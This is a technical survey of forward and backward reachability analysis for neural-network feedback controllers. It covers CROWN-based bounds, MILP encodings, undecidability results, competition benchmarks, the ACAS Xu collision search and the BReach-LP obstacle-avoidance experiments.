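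On X, the control lies between CROWN's bounds Φx + β and Ψx + α. The j-th control enters a·x′ with the coefficient (aB)ⱼ. If this coefficient is positive or zero, the upper bound on the control makes a·x′ largest, and if it is negative, the lower bound does. The tool therefore assembles a worst-case controller Υx + Γ row by row:

Υⱼ = Ψⱼ and Γⱼ = αⱼ if (aB)ⱼ ≥ 0; otherwise Υⱼ = Φⱼ and Γⱼ = βⱼ.

Substituting it into the dynamics leaves a linear function of the current state:

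a·x′ ≤ Mx + n, with M = a(A + BΥ) and n = a(BΓ + c) + max over ω of a·ω.

The bound on the next set is the maximum of Mx + n over all x in X. When X is a polytope, this is a linear program. When X is a box with center m and half-widths r₁, r₂, …, no solver is needed, because the maximum is

γ = Mm + r₁|M₁| + r₂|M₂| + … + n.

This closed form gives the same bounds about ten times as fast. For the lower bound, the tool swaps the two cases in the selection and minimizes.

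In the scalar system on [−2, 4], ReLU(x) is at least x and at most ⅔(x + 2), so the control lies between −⅓(x + 2) and −0.5x. The upper bound on the next state has M = 0.5 and n = 0.1. With center 1 and half-width 3, its maximum is 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 2.1. The lower bound is the minimum of ⅔x − ⅔ − 0.1, which is −2.1. Both bounds are exact, whereas the zonotope's upper end was 2.77. Using 0 instead of x as the lower bound on ReLU(x) is also valid, but it would raise the upper end to 4.1. CROWN does not fix the slope of the lower bound on ReLU(x), and a later version, α-CROWN, searches for a good slope by gradient methods.

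Actuator limits fit into the same scheme. If the control must stay between l and h, the tool appends two ReLU layers to the network that compute

h − ReLU((h − l) − ReLU(u − l)).

This equals l when u is below l, h when u is above h, and u in between. The relaxation must then cover the additional ReLUs, which can loosen the bounds.

Reach-LP keeps only the new box and calls CROWN again on it, so it loses the relationship between states at successive steps. To keep the relaxation tight on a large initial set, Reach-LP can split the set into cells, analyze each one, and take the union of the results. A uniform grid with ten cells per axis needs 10,000 runs for four state variables. A variant that needs less computation simulates random trajectories, finds the cell whose computed sets extend furthest beyond the simulated states, and splits only that cell.

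Everett and colleagues reported that their method cut the excess size of the computed reachable sets fivefold and took 1/150 of the computation time, compared with the best earlier method, which solved semidefinite programs. They also analyzed a system with 270 state variables, though its dynamics were linear. For nonlinear systems, later tools split the problem more selectively than plain partitioning does.

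### One step as a mixed-integer program

Combinatorial tools use the exact MILP encoding of the network, so within a step they approximate only the dynamics. The main examples for nonlinear systems are OVERTVerify (2022) and OvertPoly, which Akinwande and colleagues built on polyhedral enclosures.

Both start with OVERT, an algorithm that bounds functions of one variable by line segments. Where a function is convex, secants (segments that join points on the curve) lie above it and tangents lie below it, and the reverse holds where it is concave. More segments give tighter bounds. For x² on [0, 2], one secant is up to 1 too high, while two secants that meet at x = 1 are at most 0.25 too high.

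The dynamics of the car contain the product x₄·cos(x₃), speed times the cosine of the steering angle. OVERTVerify adds variables for the factors and writes the multiplication as constraints between them. OvertPoly instead lays a grid over x₃ and x₄ and computes a lower bound L(p) and an upper bound U(p) for the product at each grid point p. It then divides the grid into triangles and, over each triangle, joins the lower bounds at the corners with one flat surface and the upper bounds with another. The solid between the lower and upper surfaces, called the polyhedral enclosure, contains the graph of the product.

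To describe this solid to a solver, OvertPoly gives every grid point a weight λⱼ ≥ 0, with all weights adding up to 1, and every triangle a binary variable. At most one binary variable may equal 1, and only the corners of that triangle may have nonzero weights. The state and the function value y then satisfy

x = Σ λⱼpⱼ and Σ λⱼL(pⱼ) ≤ y ≤ Σ λⱼU(pⱼ).

With more than two variables, higher-dimensional simplices take the place of the triangles.

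The solver now has a full description of one step. For each state variable i, it finds the minimum and the maximum of

xᵢ + (yᵢ + uᵢ + εᵢ)·δ

over all states in the current box and all disturbances in E. These values are the sides of the next box. A system with n state variables therefore requires 2n MILPs per step. For a benchmark with six state variables and 50 steps, that makes 600.

Much of OvertPoly's speed comes from modeling each state variable's update using only the variables it depends on. In adaptive cruise control, a benchmark in which one car follows another, each of the six update functions depends on only two or three state variables, and exploiting this cut the time from 186 seconds to 12. Reducing the number of binary variables helped less. The standard encoding needs one per simplex. A compact encoding needs only about the base-2 logarithm of that number, but it cut the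 time only from 520 to 354 seconds on a cart benchmark called TORA, and from 1,949 to 1,634 on the car. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that binary variables are not the main driver of the solving time.

OvertPoly is faster than OVERTVerify but somewhat less precise. On cruise control, it was nine times as fast, and its final set was about 2% larger in volume. On the car, it was four times as fast, and its final set was about 60% larger.

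### Concrete, symbolic and hybrid schedules

Concrete analysis solves problems of constant size, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the horizon as long as the sets stay small. If the sets grow, more neurons have inputs that could be positive or negative, and each step becomes harder to solve. The solving time of a symbolic MILP can grow exponentially with the number of steps it covers.

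A hybrid schedule limits both problems by taking a box only every k steps. How much this helps depends on the dynamics. For the square that turns 45 degrees each step, boxing every second step removes the error, because two turns bring the square back into line with the axes. If the tool boxes every third step instead, each box still multiplies the side length by 1.41, so over nine steps it would grow to about 2.8, compared with 22.6 if the tool boxed every step.

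Akinwande and colleagues used concrete analysis for three benchmarks and needed the hybrid schedule only for the car, where they covered the 50 steps in five symbolic blocks of ten. To measure how running time grows with k, they ran both combinatorial tools on a rigid-body aircraft model with six state variables and increased k from 1 to 20. OVERTVerify exceeded a three-hour limit at k = 3. OvertPoly was still under the limit at k = 20, but by then its sets were several orders of magnitude larger, and therefore looser, than OVERTVerify's.

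Symbolic analysis does not require a MILP. CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, does it by propagating linear bounds through all the steps at once, so the bounds on a late state are still functions of the initial state and the disturbances. It runs a concrete pass first, then runs the symbolic computation only for the sets that fail the concrete check.

### What no algorithm can decide

Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Even for a single pass through a ReLU network, deciding whether some input in one polyhedron leads to an output in another is NP-complete. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann attribute this result to earlier work and prove that when the network runs in a loop with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system ever reaches a target set.

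The proof uses a neural-network controller to simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer that stores a line number and two counters. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter unless it is zero, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will halt. Schilling and Zimmermann use the line number and the counters as the three state variables and construct a network with one block per instruction. A few ReLUs in each block produce a signal that is 1 when the current line is the block's own and 0 otherwise, so only one block changes the state. Each pass through the network then executes one instruction, and the controlled system only copies the network's output into the next state.

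This system reaches a state with the last line number exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for the reachability problem would also solve the halting problem. The network needs only six hidden layers and integer weights, and the initial set is a single state. If the state can have more variables, one hidden layer is enough.

The problem is semi-decidable for a class of systems that includes those switching between linear maps. An algorithm that checks one step after another will eventually find a path to the target if one exists, but it may run forever if none does.

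A reach-avoid specification has a finite horizon, so the undecidability result does not apply to it directly. If the dynamics are piecewise linear, T steps of the system are equivalent to one larger ReLU network, and one can infer that checking the avoid property is still an NP-complete kind of problem. These results describe the difficulty of the problem whichever method is used, so they favor neither forward nor backward analysis.

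### Run times on the competition benchmarks

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition among verification tools, has a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools applied to 12 benchmarks, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the next edition. Ten of the eleven people who wrote the 2025 report also wrote the 2026 one, so the set of tools has probably changed little. CORA, JuliaReach, NNV, immrax and CROWN-Reach have all competed, and all five propagate sets forward.

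CLIPPER, published in September 2026, goes beyond several of these tools by using the technique that made network verifiers strong. It computes linear bounds for the whole horizon. If they are too loose to prove the specification, it splits the problem in two and repeats this on each half until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. It can split on the sign of a neuron's input, or on whether a state variable at some step is above or below a threshold. It chooses the split that it estimates, from gradients, would improve the bound most. A graphics card processes many parts at once.

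Splitting states in the middle of the horizon has no equivalent in the analysis of a network alone. On two benchmarks where Akinwande and colleagues stopped at 96 parts, splitting mid-horizon gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set, and took 15 to 25% more time.

They also timed CLIPPER against five other tools on the 2025 competition benchmarks. They converted the continuous-time systems to discrete steps and adapted immrax and CROWN-Reach accordingly, so these times, given in seconds, are not the competition's own results. A cross means the tool failed or its sets were too imprecise, and a dash means it does not support the benchmark. Specifications marked with an asterisk do not hold, and for these the table gives the time to compute the sets.

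| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 60.4 | 10.0 | × | 12.0 | 111.0 | 0.5 |
| Car (unicycle) | 4 | 50 | 13.3 | × | × | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 | 79.1 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 2.0 | 6.1 | × | 562.0 | 984.0 | 0.7 |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 10 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.3 |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 10 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – | – | 0.1 |
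| Pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 265.1 | × | × | – | – | 865.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 7.4 | × | × | – | – | 105.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | × | 20.0 | 2.4 | – | – | 3.5 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | × | 61.1 | × | – | – | 14.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | × | × | × | – | – | × |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | × | × | × | – | – | × |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold, and CORA proved five. The two older combinatorial tools support only four of the twelve benchmarks, mainly because, unlike CLIPPER, they require ReLU activations for their MILP encoding.

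The networks in these benchmarks are small. The pendulum controller has two hidden layers of 25 neurons, cruise control has five layers of 20, TORA 1 has three of 100, and the car has one of 500. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Akinwande and colleagues trained new TORA controllers to imitate an optimizing controller. OvertPoly's running time fell from 562 seconds to about 2 for the new controller with the original architecture, and rose only to 3 seconds when every layer was twice as wide.

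OvertPoly took 1,308, 1,165 and 2,952 seconds on new car controllers with 250, 500 and 1,000 neurons, respectively. The final sets in these car runs, including those from OVERTVerify, have volumes between 23 and 54, while the goal box has a volume of about 0.035. Sets this large cannot fit inside the goal box, so they do not prove that the car is in the goal at the last step. The times only measure how long the tools took to compute the sets.

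Comparisons between tools also depend heavily on their settings. In the polyhedral-enclosure experiments, CORA produced a set far too large to verify TORA and crashed on the car. In the newer experiments, it verified TORA in 2 seconds and the car in 13, and its final sets were the smallest on both. The earlier failures therefore do not show that propagation is too imprecise for these systems. The user chooses CORA's parameters, and these may have differed between the two papers.

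### Where forward analysis still loses precision

The wrapping effect is still visible in the newest results. CLIPPER reports each set as an axis-aligned box, whereas CORA uses zonotopes, which can rotate with the system. CORA is faster on the car and on both navigation benchmarks, where the dynamics rotate the set as the heading changes. Akinwande and colleagues consider wrapping the likely reason. CLIPPER can compensate by splitting the problem into more parts, which is why it takes 106 seconds on Navigation 2 instead of 7.

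A long horizon is most harmful when nothing counteracts this growth. A controller that draws trajectories together can offset it. If the turning system also halved all distances at every step, boxing would enlarge the set by a factor of 1.41 and the contraction would shrink it by a factor of 2, so the box would get smaller over time, though it would still be looser than necessary. This may partly explain why some 50-step benchmarks are easy, although cruise control also has a specification that depends on only a few state variables.

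Tools must trade precision against speed in higher dimensions. CORA gave the tightest sets on six of the twelve benchmarks but failed on the airplane system, which has 12 state variables, and the attitude-control system, which has 6. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to a representation that requires more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow. No tool solved the 12-dimensional quadrotor or the docking problem, which has only four state variables, so dimension alone does not explain which systems are hard. Trajectories that branch around an obstacle cause a separate kind of failure.

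A forward proof also covers only the initial set it started from. In the car benchmark, the starting position lies in a square with sides of 0.05. Covering a square with sides of 1 with squares of that size would take 400 runs. If each run took as long as the original, CORA would take about an hour and a half and OvertPoly about 18 days, and both would still cover only a narrow range of steering angles and speeds.

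## The first backward methods for neural-network controllers, 2021 to 2022

A single backward computation from an obstacle would cover every starting point, whereas a forward proof covers only one small initial set. But the computation needs the set of states from which the network steers the system into the obstacle, and existing verifiers could only propagate sets forward through a network. The first backward methods therefore look for earlier states by other means and run or bound the network only in the forward direction.

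### Why a network cannot simply run in reverse

Because the ReLU sends every negative input to 0, even a very simple system can have an infinite backward set. Suppose a controller subtracts the whole of every positive state:

next x = x − ReLU(x).

All positive states move to 0 and negative states stay where they are, so the preimage of [0, 1] is [0, ∞). If [0, 1] were an obstacle, one backward step would mark every state from 0 upward as dangerous.

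The weight matrices can also lose information, so changing the activation function does not solve the problem. The leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to 0, so each output comes from exactly one input. But if the first layer of a controller with two state variables computes only the sum x₁ + x₂, the states (1, 3) and (−100, 104) still produce the same control. Larger matrices lose information in this way whenever they are rank-deficient, meaning that some nonzero change in the input leaves the output unchanged. Some researchers have designed invertible networks or training procedures that encourage invertibility, but Everett and colleagues wanted a method for ordinary networks, however they were trained.

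The preimage in the example is infinite only because the control has no limit. Moving from state 1,000 to 0 takes a control of −1,000. If the actuator cannot go below −6, states above 6 move down by 6, and the preimage of [0, 1] shrinks to [0, 7].

### Exact enumeration of the linear pieces

A ReLU network consists of many affine functions joined together. Once it is known which neurons are on (have a positive input) and which are off, each ReLU acts as either the identity or zero, and the whole network reduces to one affine map Cx + d. The inputs that produce a given on/off pattern form a polyhedral cell with at most one face per neuron. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, which appeared at a robotics conference in 2021, used these cells to compute exact backward sets. For a target {y : Ay ≤ b}, the part of the preimage that lies in a cell P is

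{ x ∈ P : ACx ≤ b − Ad }.

This formula substitutes the affine map into the target's inequalities, so C does not need an inverse.

The halving controller without disturbance, next x = x − 0.5·ReLU(x), has two cells. For x ≤ 0 the next state is x, and for x ≥ 0 it is 0.5x. With the target [−0.5, 0.5], the first cell contributes [−0.5, 0] and the second contributes [0, 1], so the exact preimage is [−0.5, 1].

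A larger network has too many possible patterns to try, so RPM finds the cells by moving from one to the next. It evaluates the network at a starting point, records the on/off pattern and derives one linear inequality per neuron. Many of these inequalities are redundant, so it uses linear programs to identify the ones that form the cell's faces. It then crosses each face by switching the neurons responsible for it. This can activate or deactivate inequalities in later layers, so RPM updates those too. It repeats the procedure in each new cell until no unvisited neighbors remain.

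Vincent and Schwager chain copies of the network to cover several time steps. They trained a 12-neuron network to predict how a damped pendulum moves in a tenth of a second. Fifty copies form a 600-neuron network that predicts five seconds ahead. RPM found 2,781 cells over starting angles up to 90 degrees and speeds up to 90 degrees per second in either direction, and the forward computation took 87 seconds on a 2013 laptop. A backward computation requires only one more intersection per cell.

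Vincent and Schwager then computed backward which states end up within 5 degrees of angle 0, at speeds of at most 2 degrees per second, after the 50 steps. This target surrounds the state where the damped pendulum settles, with angle 0 and speed 0. All the states found to lead there had positive angles. A real pendulum behaves the same on both sides, so the learned model was defective.

The number of cells limits the method. Vincent and Schwager cite an estimate that a network with N neurons and k inputs has about N^k patterns in practice, far fewer than the 2^N that are conceivable. The pendulum has only two inputs, but for a controller with 500 neurons and four inputs, such as the one in the car benchmark, the estimate is about 60 billion patterns for a single step, although a small region contains far fewer.

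RPM can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe cell, whereas earlier exact methods worked through the network layer by layer and had to finish before giving an answer. Vincent and Schwager tested this on four networks from the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. They checked the property that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. RPM found violations in two networks in 0.01 seconds each, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for the fastest earlier exact method. For the two networks that satisfy the property, RPM took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as that method.

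*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* points out that the pendulum network represents the dynamics, and that the method does not directly apply to a network that controls a system with known dynamics. But if those dynamics are linear, the closed loop is also affine on each cell, so the same substitution should work. A successor paper, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022), presents the method as an exact analysis tool for learned control systems.

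### Searching backward from a mid-air collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the whole ACAS Xu control loop. Checking one output of a network does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because the system issues a new command every second and the aircraft takes time to turn.

ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft turn commands when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. The original design used a large lookup table, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The five possible commands are no turn ("clear of conflict"), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The previous command and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network is active.

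The initial set contains every encounter in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometers) apart, at any relative angle and with any speeds in the operating range. The unsafe set is much smaller, containing only encounters in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (about 150 meters) apart horizontally. Earlier forward analyses of this system had covered only specific scenarios with small initial sets, whereas Bak and Tran started from the unsafe set.

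To avoid analyzing the networks' internal structure, they quantized the state, rounding it to a grid before it enters the network. Their first attempt used a grid with steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. All states in a grid cell then receive the same command, so running the network once gives the command for the whole cell. This works for networks of any size and type.

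The backward search first divides the unsafe states into parts along the grid and assigns a last command to each part. That command fixes the turn rate for one second. With the velocity components as state variables, the motion during that second is linear, dx/dt = Mx for a known matrix M. Multiplying each part by e^(−M) therefore gives exactly the states one second earlier.

The search then determines in which of these earlier states the system would have issued the command. The command before that one determines which network is active, so the search tries all five possibilities and runs the corresponding network on every grid cell that overlaps the set. It discards cells in which the network outputs a different command and repeats the procedure with the rest. If no states remain, that part of the unsafe set is unreachable. If the search reaches a cell more than 60,760 feet away, it has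 found a path from a valid initial state to a collision.

Such a path exists in the quantized system, so the original system might still avoid the collision. Bak and Tran therefore simulate the original networks from a state at the start of the path. If no collision occurs, they halve the grid steps in turn and search again. They prove that this process eventually either proves the quantized system safe or finds a collision in the original one. For systems that are unsafe only at isolated initial states, the argument relies on the finite precision of computer numbers, so it offers little practical assurance.

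### What the search found

The first grid divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 parts. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision within a minute, and simulations confirmed collisions in the original system. They occurred even under the favorable assumptions of perfect sensors, immediate turns, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

In one case, the unmanned aircraft was flying at 114 feet per second and had already cleared the path of an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. ACAS Xu then commanded a series of right turns that brought the aircraft back into that path, and a minute after the start the two were 254 feet apart. Without the system, there would have been no collision. In another case, which lasted 159 seconds, the command switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision, just as the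 relative angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so they tried to prove safety for faster aircraft. They proved the quantized system safe for speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000, and they eventually found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second by refining the grid.

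Random simulation would have had difficulty finding that case. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, there was an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters. Across 150 million such encounters, the fastest unmanned aircraft in any collision was flying at 343 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also compared their method with a forward analysis of a related system, Horizontal CAS. The forward analysis had taken 227 processor hours to examine 74 million parts, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and networks half as wide. For the same speeds, the backward method proved the quantized ACAS Xu safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 processors, which is at most about 2.2 processor hours. The comparison does not show how much of the reduction in computing time came from working backward, because the two methods also handled the networks differently. The forward method had to bound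 the networks' outputs over whole regions, while quantization meant the backward method only had to run the networks at individual points.

The safety proof also applies only to the quantized system. Rober and colleagues object that rounding the state can change the controller's behavior and that the method does not handle continuous outputs, such as a steering angle. Bak and Tran suggest keeping the rounding step in the deployed system so that the proof covers it, though this usually makes performance slightly worse. The computation needed to refine the grid remains a problem. The grid covers two position coordinates, two speeds and a heading, so halving all the steps multiplies the number of parts by 32.

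### BReach-LP: control limits first, then the network

For networks with continuous outputs, Everett and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2021, and *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* adapted it to obstacles in 2022. The resulting algorithm, BReach-LP, applies to the same kind of linear system as Reach-LP, but without disturbance:

x′ = Ax + Bu + c, with u = π(x).

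It computes a box that contains every state from which the network steers the system into a target X in one step.

BReach-LP first ignores the network and allows any control within the actuator limits U. For each state variable, it solves two linear programs:

maximize and minimize xₖ subject to Ax + Bu + c ∈ X and u ∈ U.

The results are the sides of a box R that contains the backreachable set. Next, the algorithm runs CROWN forward on R, which gives affine bounds on the network's output there. It then solves two more linear programs per state variable, in which the control has to respect these bounds:

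maximize and minimize xₖ subject to Ax + Bu + c ∈ X, Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α and x ∈ R.

These results form the final box, which contains every state that leads into the target. The network's control lies within the actuator limits, so every such state is in R, and on R the control also lies between CROWN's bounds.

This argument fails if the network can exceed the limits used in the first step. For the halving controller and the target [−0.5, 0.5], limits of −0.25 and 0 would give R = [−0.5, 0.75]. This set omits the state 0.9, although the controller moves it to 0.45, inside the target. The system must therefore enforce the limits, for example by clipping the control. Even when the control is limited, R is unbounded in any direction in the state space that the matrix A maps to zero. Later work by Rober and colleagues prevents this by adding the operating domain as a constraint.

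### The halving controller, one step back

With control limits [−6, 6], the first two linear programs for the halving controller find the smallest and largest x for which x + u can lie in [−0.5, 0.5]. These two values give the backreachable set [−6.5, 6.5].

On this interval, the ReLU satisfies

0 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5(x + 6.5).

The control is −0.5·ReLU(x), so it lies between −0.25(x + 6.5) and 0. The next state then lies between 0.75x − 1.625 and x. Some value in this range belongs to the target if

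0.75x − 1.625 ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ −0.5,

which gives the outer approximation [−0.5, 2.83]. The true set is [−0.5, 1]. If CROWN used x instead of 0 as the lower bound on the ReLU, the result would be [−1, 2.83], so the better choice here is the opposite of the one in the forward example.

Most of the error comes from the size of the region over which CROWN bounds the network. The actuator could push the system into the target from as far away as 6.5, but the controller never does. With actuator limits of −4 and 0, R would be only [−0.5, 4.5], and the same calculation would give [−0.5, 1.32].

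The 2021 method uses the same box and the same bounds to compute an inner approximation, for proving that the system reaches a goal. It keeps only the states from which every control between the bounds leads into the target. Since the bounds are affine, this condition is a set of linear inequalities that Everett and colleagues write down in closed form. They describe a polytope, and once R is known, no further linear programs are needed. In the scalar example, the conditions are

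0.75x − 1.625 ≥ −0.5 and x ≤ 0.5.

The first condition requires x to be at least 1.5, so no state satisfies both, and the inner approximation is empty. This approximation is still valid, but it can't be used to prove anything.

Both methods become more precise if they divide R into cells, run CROWN on each cell separately and combine the results. For the scalar system, equal cells give the following sets:

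| Cells | Outer approximation | Inner approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.5, 2.83] | empty |
| 2 | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |
| 3 | [−0.5, 1.39] | [0.06, 0.5] |
| 5 | [−0.5, 1.10] | [−0.23, 0.5] |
| 7 | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.36, 0.5] and [0.93, 1] |
| 13 | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |

Two cells are enough for an exact result because the boundary between them happens to be at 0, where the ReLU bends. A network with many neurons bends in many places, and a uniform grid will not line up with all of them.

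BReach-LP's linear programs can exclude part of a cell, so with one cell it returns [−0.5, 2.83]. A simpler method would compute each cell's forward image and keep the whole cell if that image overlaps the target. From the same bounds, it would return all of [−6.5, 6.5].

### The price of a uniform grid

For n state variables, N cells and τ backward steps, BReach-LP solves

2·n·N·τ

linear programs. This leaves out the 2n that compute R at each step, which hardly matter when there are many cells. For fixed N, the count grows only linearly with the number of state variables. But a uniform grid with r cells per axis has N = rⁿ cells, so keeping the same resolution makes the count grow exponentially. With four cells per axis and nine steps, the numbers are:

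| State variables | Cells | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 576 |
| 4 | 256 | 18,432 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 442,368 |
| 12 | 16.8 million | 3.6 billion |

The first row corresponds to the paper's ground-robot experiment, which took 2.35 seconds, or about 4 milliseconds per linear program. At that rate, a system with six state variables would take half an hour and one with twelve would take about 170 days. The real times would probably be longer, because larger systems also have larger linear programs.

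Forward methods that split the initial set on a uniform grid have the same exponential growth, but they often start with a small set. BReach-LP has to split the backreachable box again at every step, and most of that box may consist of states that cannot reach the target in one step. In the scalar example, the box is 13 wide and the true set is 1.5 wide. For four independent copies of this system, the true set would fill about 1/5,600 of the box, so nearly all the cells of a uniform grid would lie outside it. Rober and colleagues later replaced the uniform grid with guided partitioning, which chooses where to split.

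### ReBReach-LP: tracing every step back to the target

BReach-LP uses each computed box as the target for the next backward step, so its errors accumulate. For the halving controller, the second step starts from [−0.5, 2.83] instead of the true one-step set [−0.5, 1]. The backreachable set grows to [−6.5, 8.83], which loosens CROWN's bounds. The computed two-step set is [−0.5, 6.61], compared with the true set [−0.5, 2].

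A second algorithm from the same paper, ReBReach-LP, reduces this error. It first runs BReach-LP over the whole horizon and then recomputes every box except the one nearest the target. In this second pass, CROWN bounds the network on the boxes from the first pass rather than on the backreachable sets, which are usually much larger. The linear programs also include the constraints for all the later steps, so a state qualifies only if it can move through the later boxes and end in the original target, with every control within CROWN's bounds.

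In the scalar example, the upper bound on the ReLU becomes 0.93(x + 0.5) for the earlier step and 0.85(x + 0.5) for the later one. The largest state that can reach [−0.5, 0.5] in two steps under these bounds is 2.75, so the two-step set shrinks from [−0.5, 6.61] to [−0.5, 2.75]. The second pass almost doubles the number of linear programs, to 2·n·N·(2τ − 1), and the programs for early steps contain more constraints.

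The paper compares the two algorithms on a double integrator, a standard test system with a position p and a velocity v:

next p = p + v + 0.5u, next v = v + u.

The controller has two hidden layers of five neurons and imitates an optimizing controller. The error is the excess area of the computed box relative to the tightest box around the true set, which the experimenters estimated by simulation. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make the error of an outer approximation negative.)

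| Algorithm | Time | Error at the final step |
|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 1.35 s | 21.96 |
| ReBReach-LP | 3.38 s | 2.74 |

ReBReach-LP took 2.5 times as long as BReach-LP and reduced the error by 88%. BReach-LP's error of 21.96 means that its box had about 23 times the area of the reference box. The ReBReach-LP box still had almost four times the area of the reference box, on a system with two state variables, linear dynamics and ten hidden neurons.

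## The obstacle-avoidance case in which forward analysis fails

The double-integrator test measured how tight backward sets are but did not show why they might be preferable to forward sets. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* shows this in a second experiment, in which a robot drives around an obstacle and only the backward method can prove that the robot is safe.

### A robot that can pass on either side

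The robot is a unicycle, a vehicle that drives forward and turns. A change of control variables, called feedback linearisation, reduces it to a point whose position p = (p_x, p_y) changes each second by the velocity that the network chooses:

next p = p + u(p).

The obstacle is a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions. The network has two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons. It learned from 100,000 sampled positions to imitate a vector field that flows from left to right and parts around the square. Rober and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, give the field as

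u_x = 1 + 2p_x / (p_x² + p_y²),

u_y = p_y / (p_x² + p_y²) + 2·sign(p_y)·s′(p_x/2 + 2),

with both components clipped to between −1 and 1. Here s′ is the derivative of the sigmoid, a bump that peaks when its argument is 0. The sideways push is therefore strongest at p_x = −4, in front of the obstacle. It points up for a robot above the horizontal axis and down for one below it. (The earlier paper prints a sign that would put the peak at p_x = 4, behind the obstacle, presumably a misprint.)

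In the first run, the initial set is a unit square centered at (−5, 1). It lies entirely above the horizontal axis, and every trajectory passes above the obstacle. Reach-LP, the forward method, computes tight boxes that miss the obstacle at all nine steps. In the second run, the square is centered at (−5, 0), so some trajectories pass above the obstacle and others below. The forward boxes now cover both groups of trajectories and the space between them, including the obstacle, so Reach-LP cannot certify that the robot avoids it.

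BReach-LP, which starts from the obstacle, certifies this second case over the same nine steps. Its backward sets stay close to the obstacle and never touch the initial square. The computation took 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward analysis. Rober and colleagues needed 2.0 seconds with a later version of the backward algorithm.

### Why the forward boxes hit the obstacle

Following the vector field by hand shows the problem. In the table, three robots start at p_x = −5: one just above the axis, one just below it, and one that receives no sideways push.

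| Step | Just above the axis | No sideways push | Just below the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−5, 0) | (−5, 0) | (−5, 0) |
| 3 | (−3.34, 1.55) | (−3.37, 0) | (−3.34, −1.55) |
| 6 | (−1.63, 3.41) | (−2.40, 0) | (−1.63, −3.41) |
| 8 | (0.04, 4.54) | (−2.13, 0) | (0.04, −4.54) |

A convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points. At step 8, the segment between the upper and lower robots passes through (0.04, 0), almost the center of the obstacle. Every convex set that contains both robots therefore overlaps the obstacle, and tighter bounds on the network would not remove the overlap.

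The middle column matters because the vector field jumps from an upward to a downward push at the axis, while a ReLU network is continuous, so its sideways push must be zero somewhere near the axis. A robot there drives straight at the obstacle. Its forward speed on the axis is 1 + 2/p_x, which falls to 0 at p_x = −2, so it slows and stops one unit short of the square.

Because a continuous function also maps a connected set to a connected set, one can infer that the exact forward set at step 8 is a single horseshoe-shaped piece, with one arm on each side of the obstacle and the bend in front of it. The calculation uses the field rather than the network that imitates it, but the backward proof leads to the same conclusion. If no state in the initial square leads into the obstacle, then no exact forward set from that square touches the obstacle. A forward method with exact sets would therefore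 have certified the robot. The failure comes from enclosing the horseshoe in one convex shape, not from analyzing forward.

### The faulty network and the early stop

A method that certified every controller would also pass this test, so the experiment includes a control in which the network is retrained with a deliberate bug that makes it steer toward the obstacle along the line p_y = −p_x. A robot that starts around (−5, 1) moves up to this line and reaches the obstacle after six seconds. The fifth and sixth backward sets overlap the initial square, so ReBReach-LP does not certify the network. The overlap alone would not prove a collision, but the simulated trajectories do collide with the obstacle.

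The paper also claims that backward analysis can finish early. If the network avoids the obstacle from every state, the backward set is empty and the computation can stop, whereas forward analysis has to continue to the end of the horizon.

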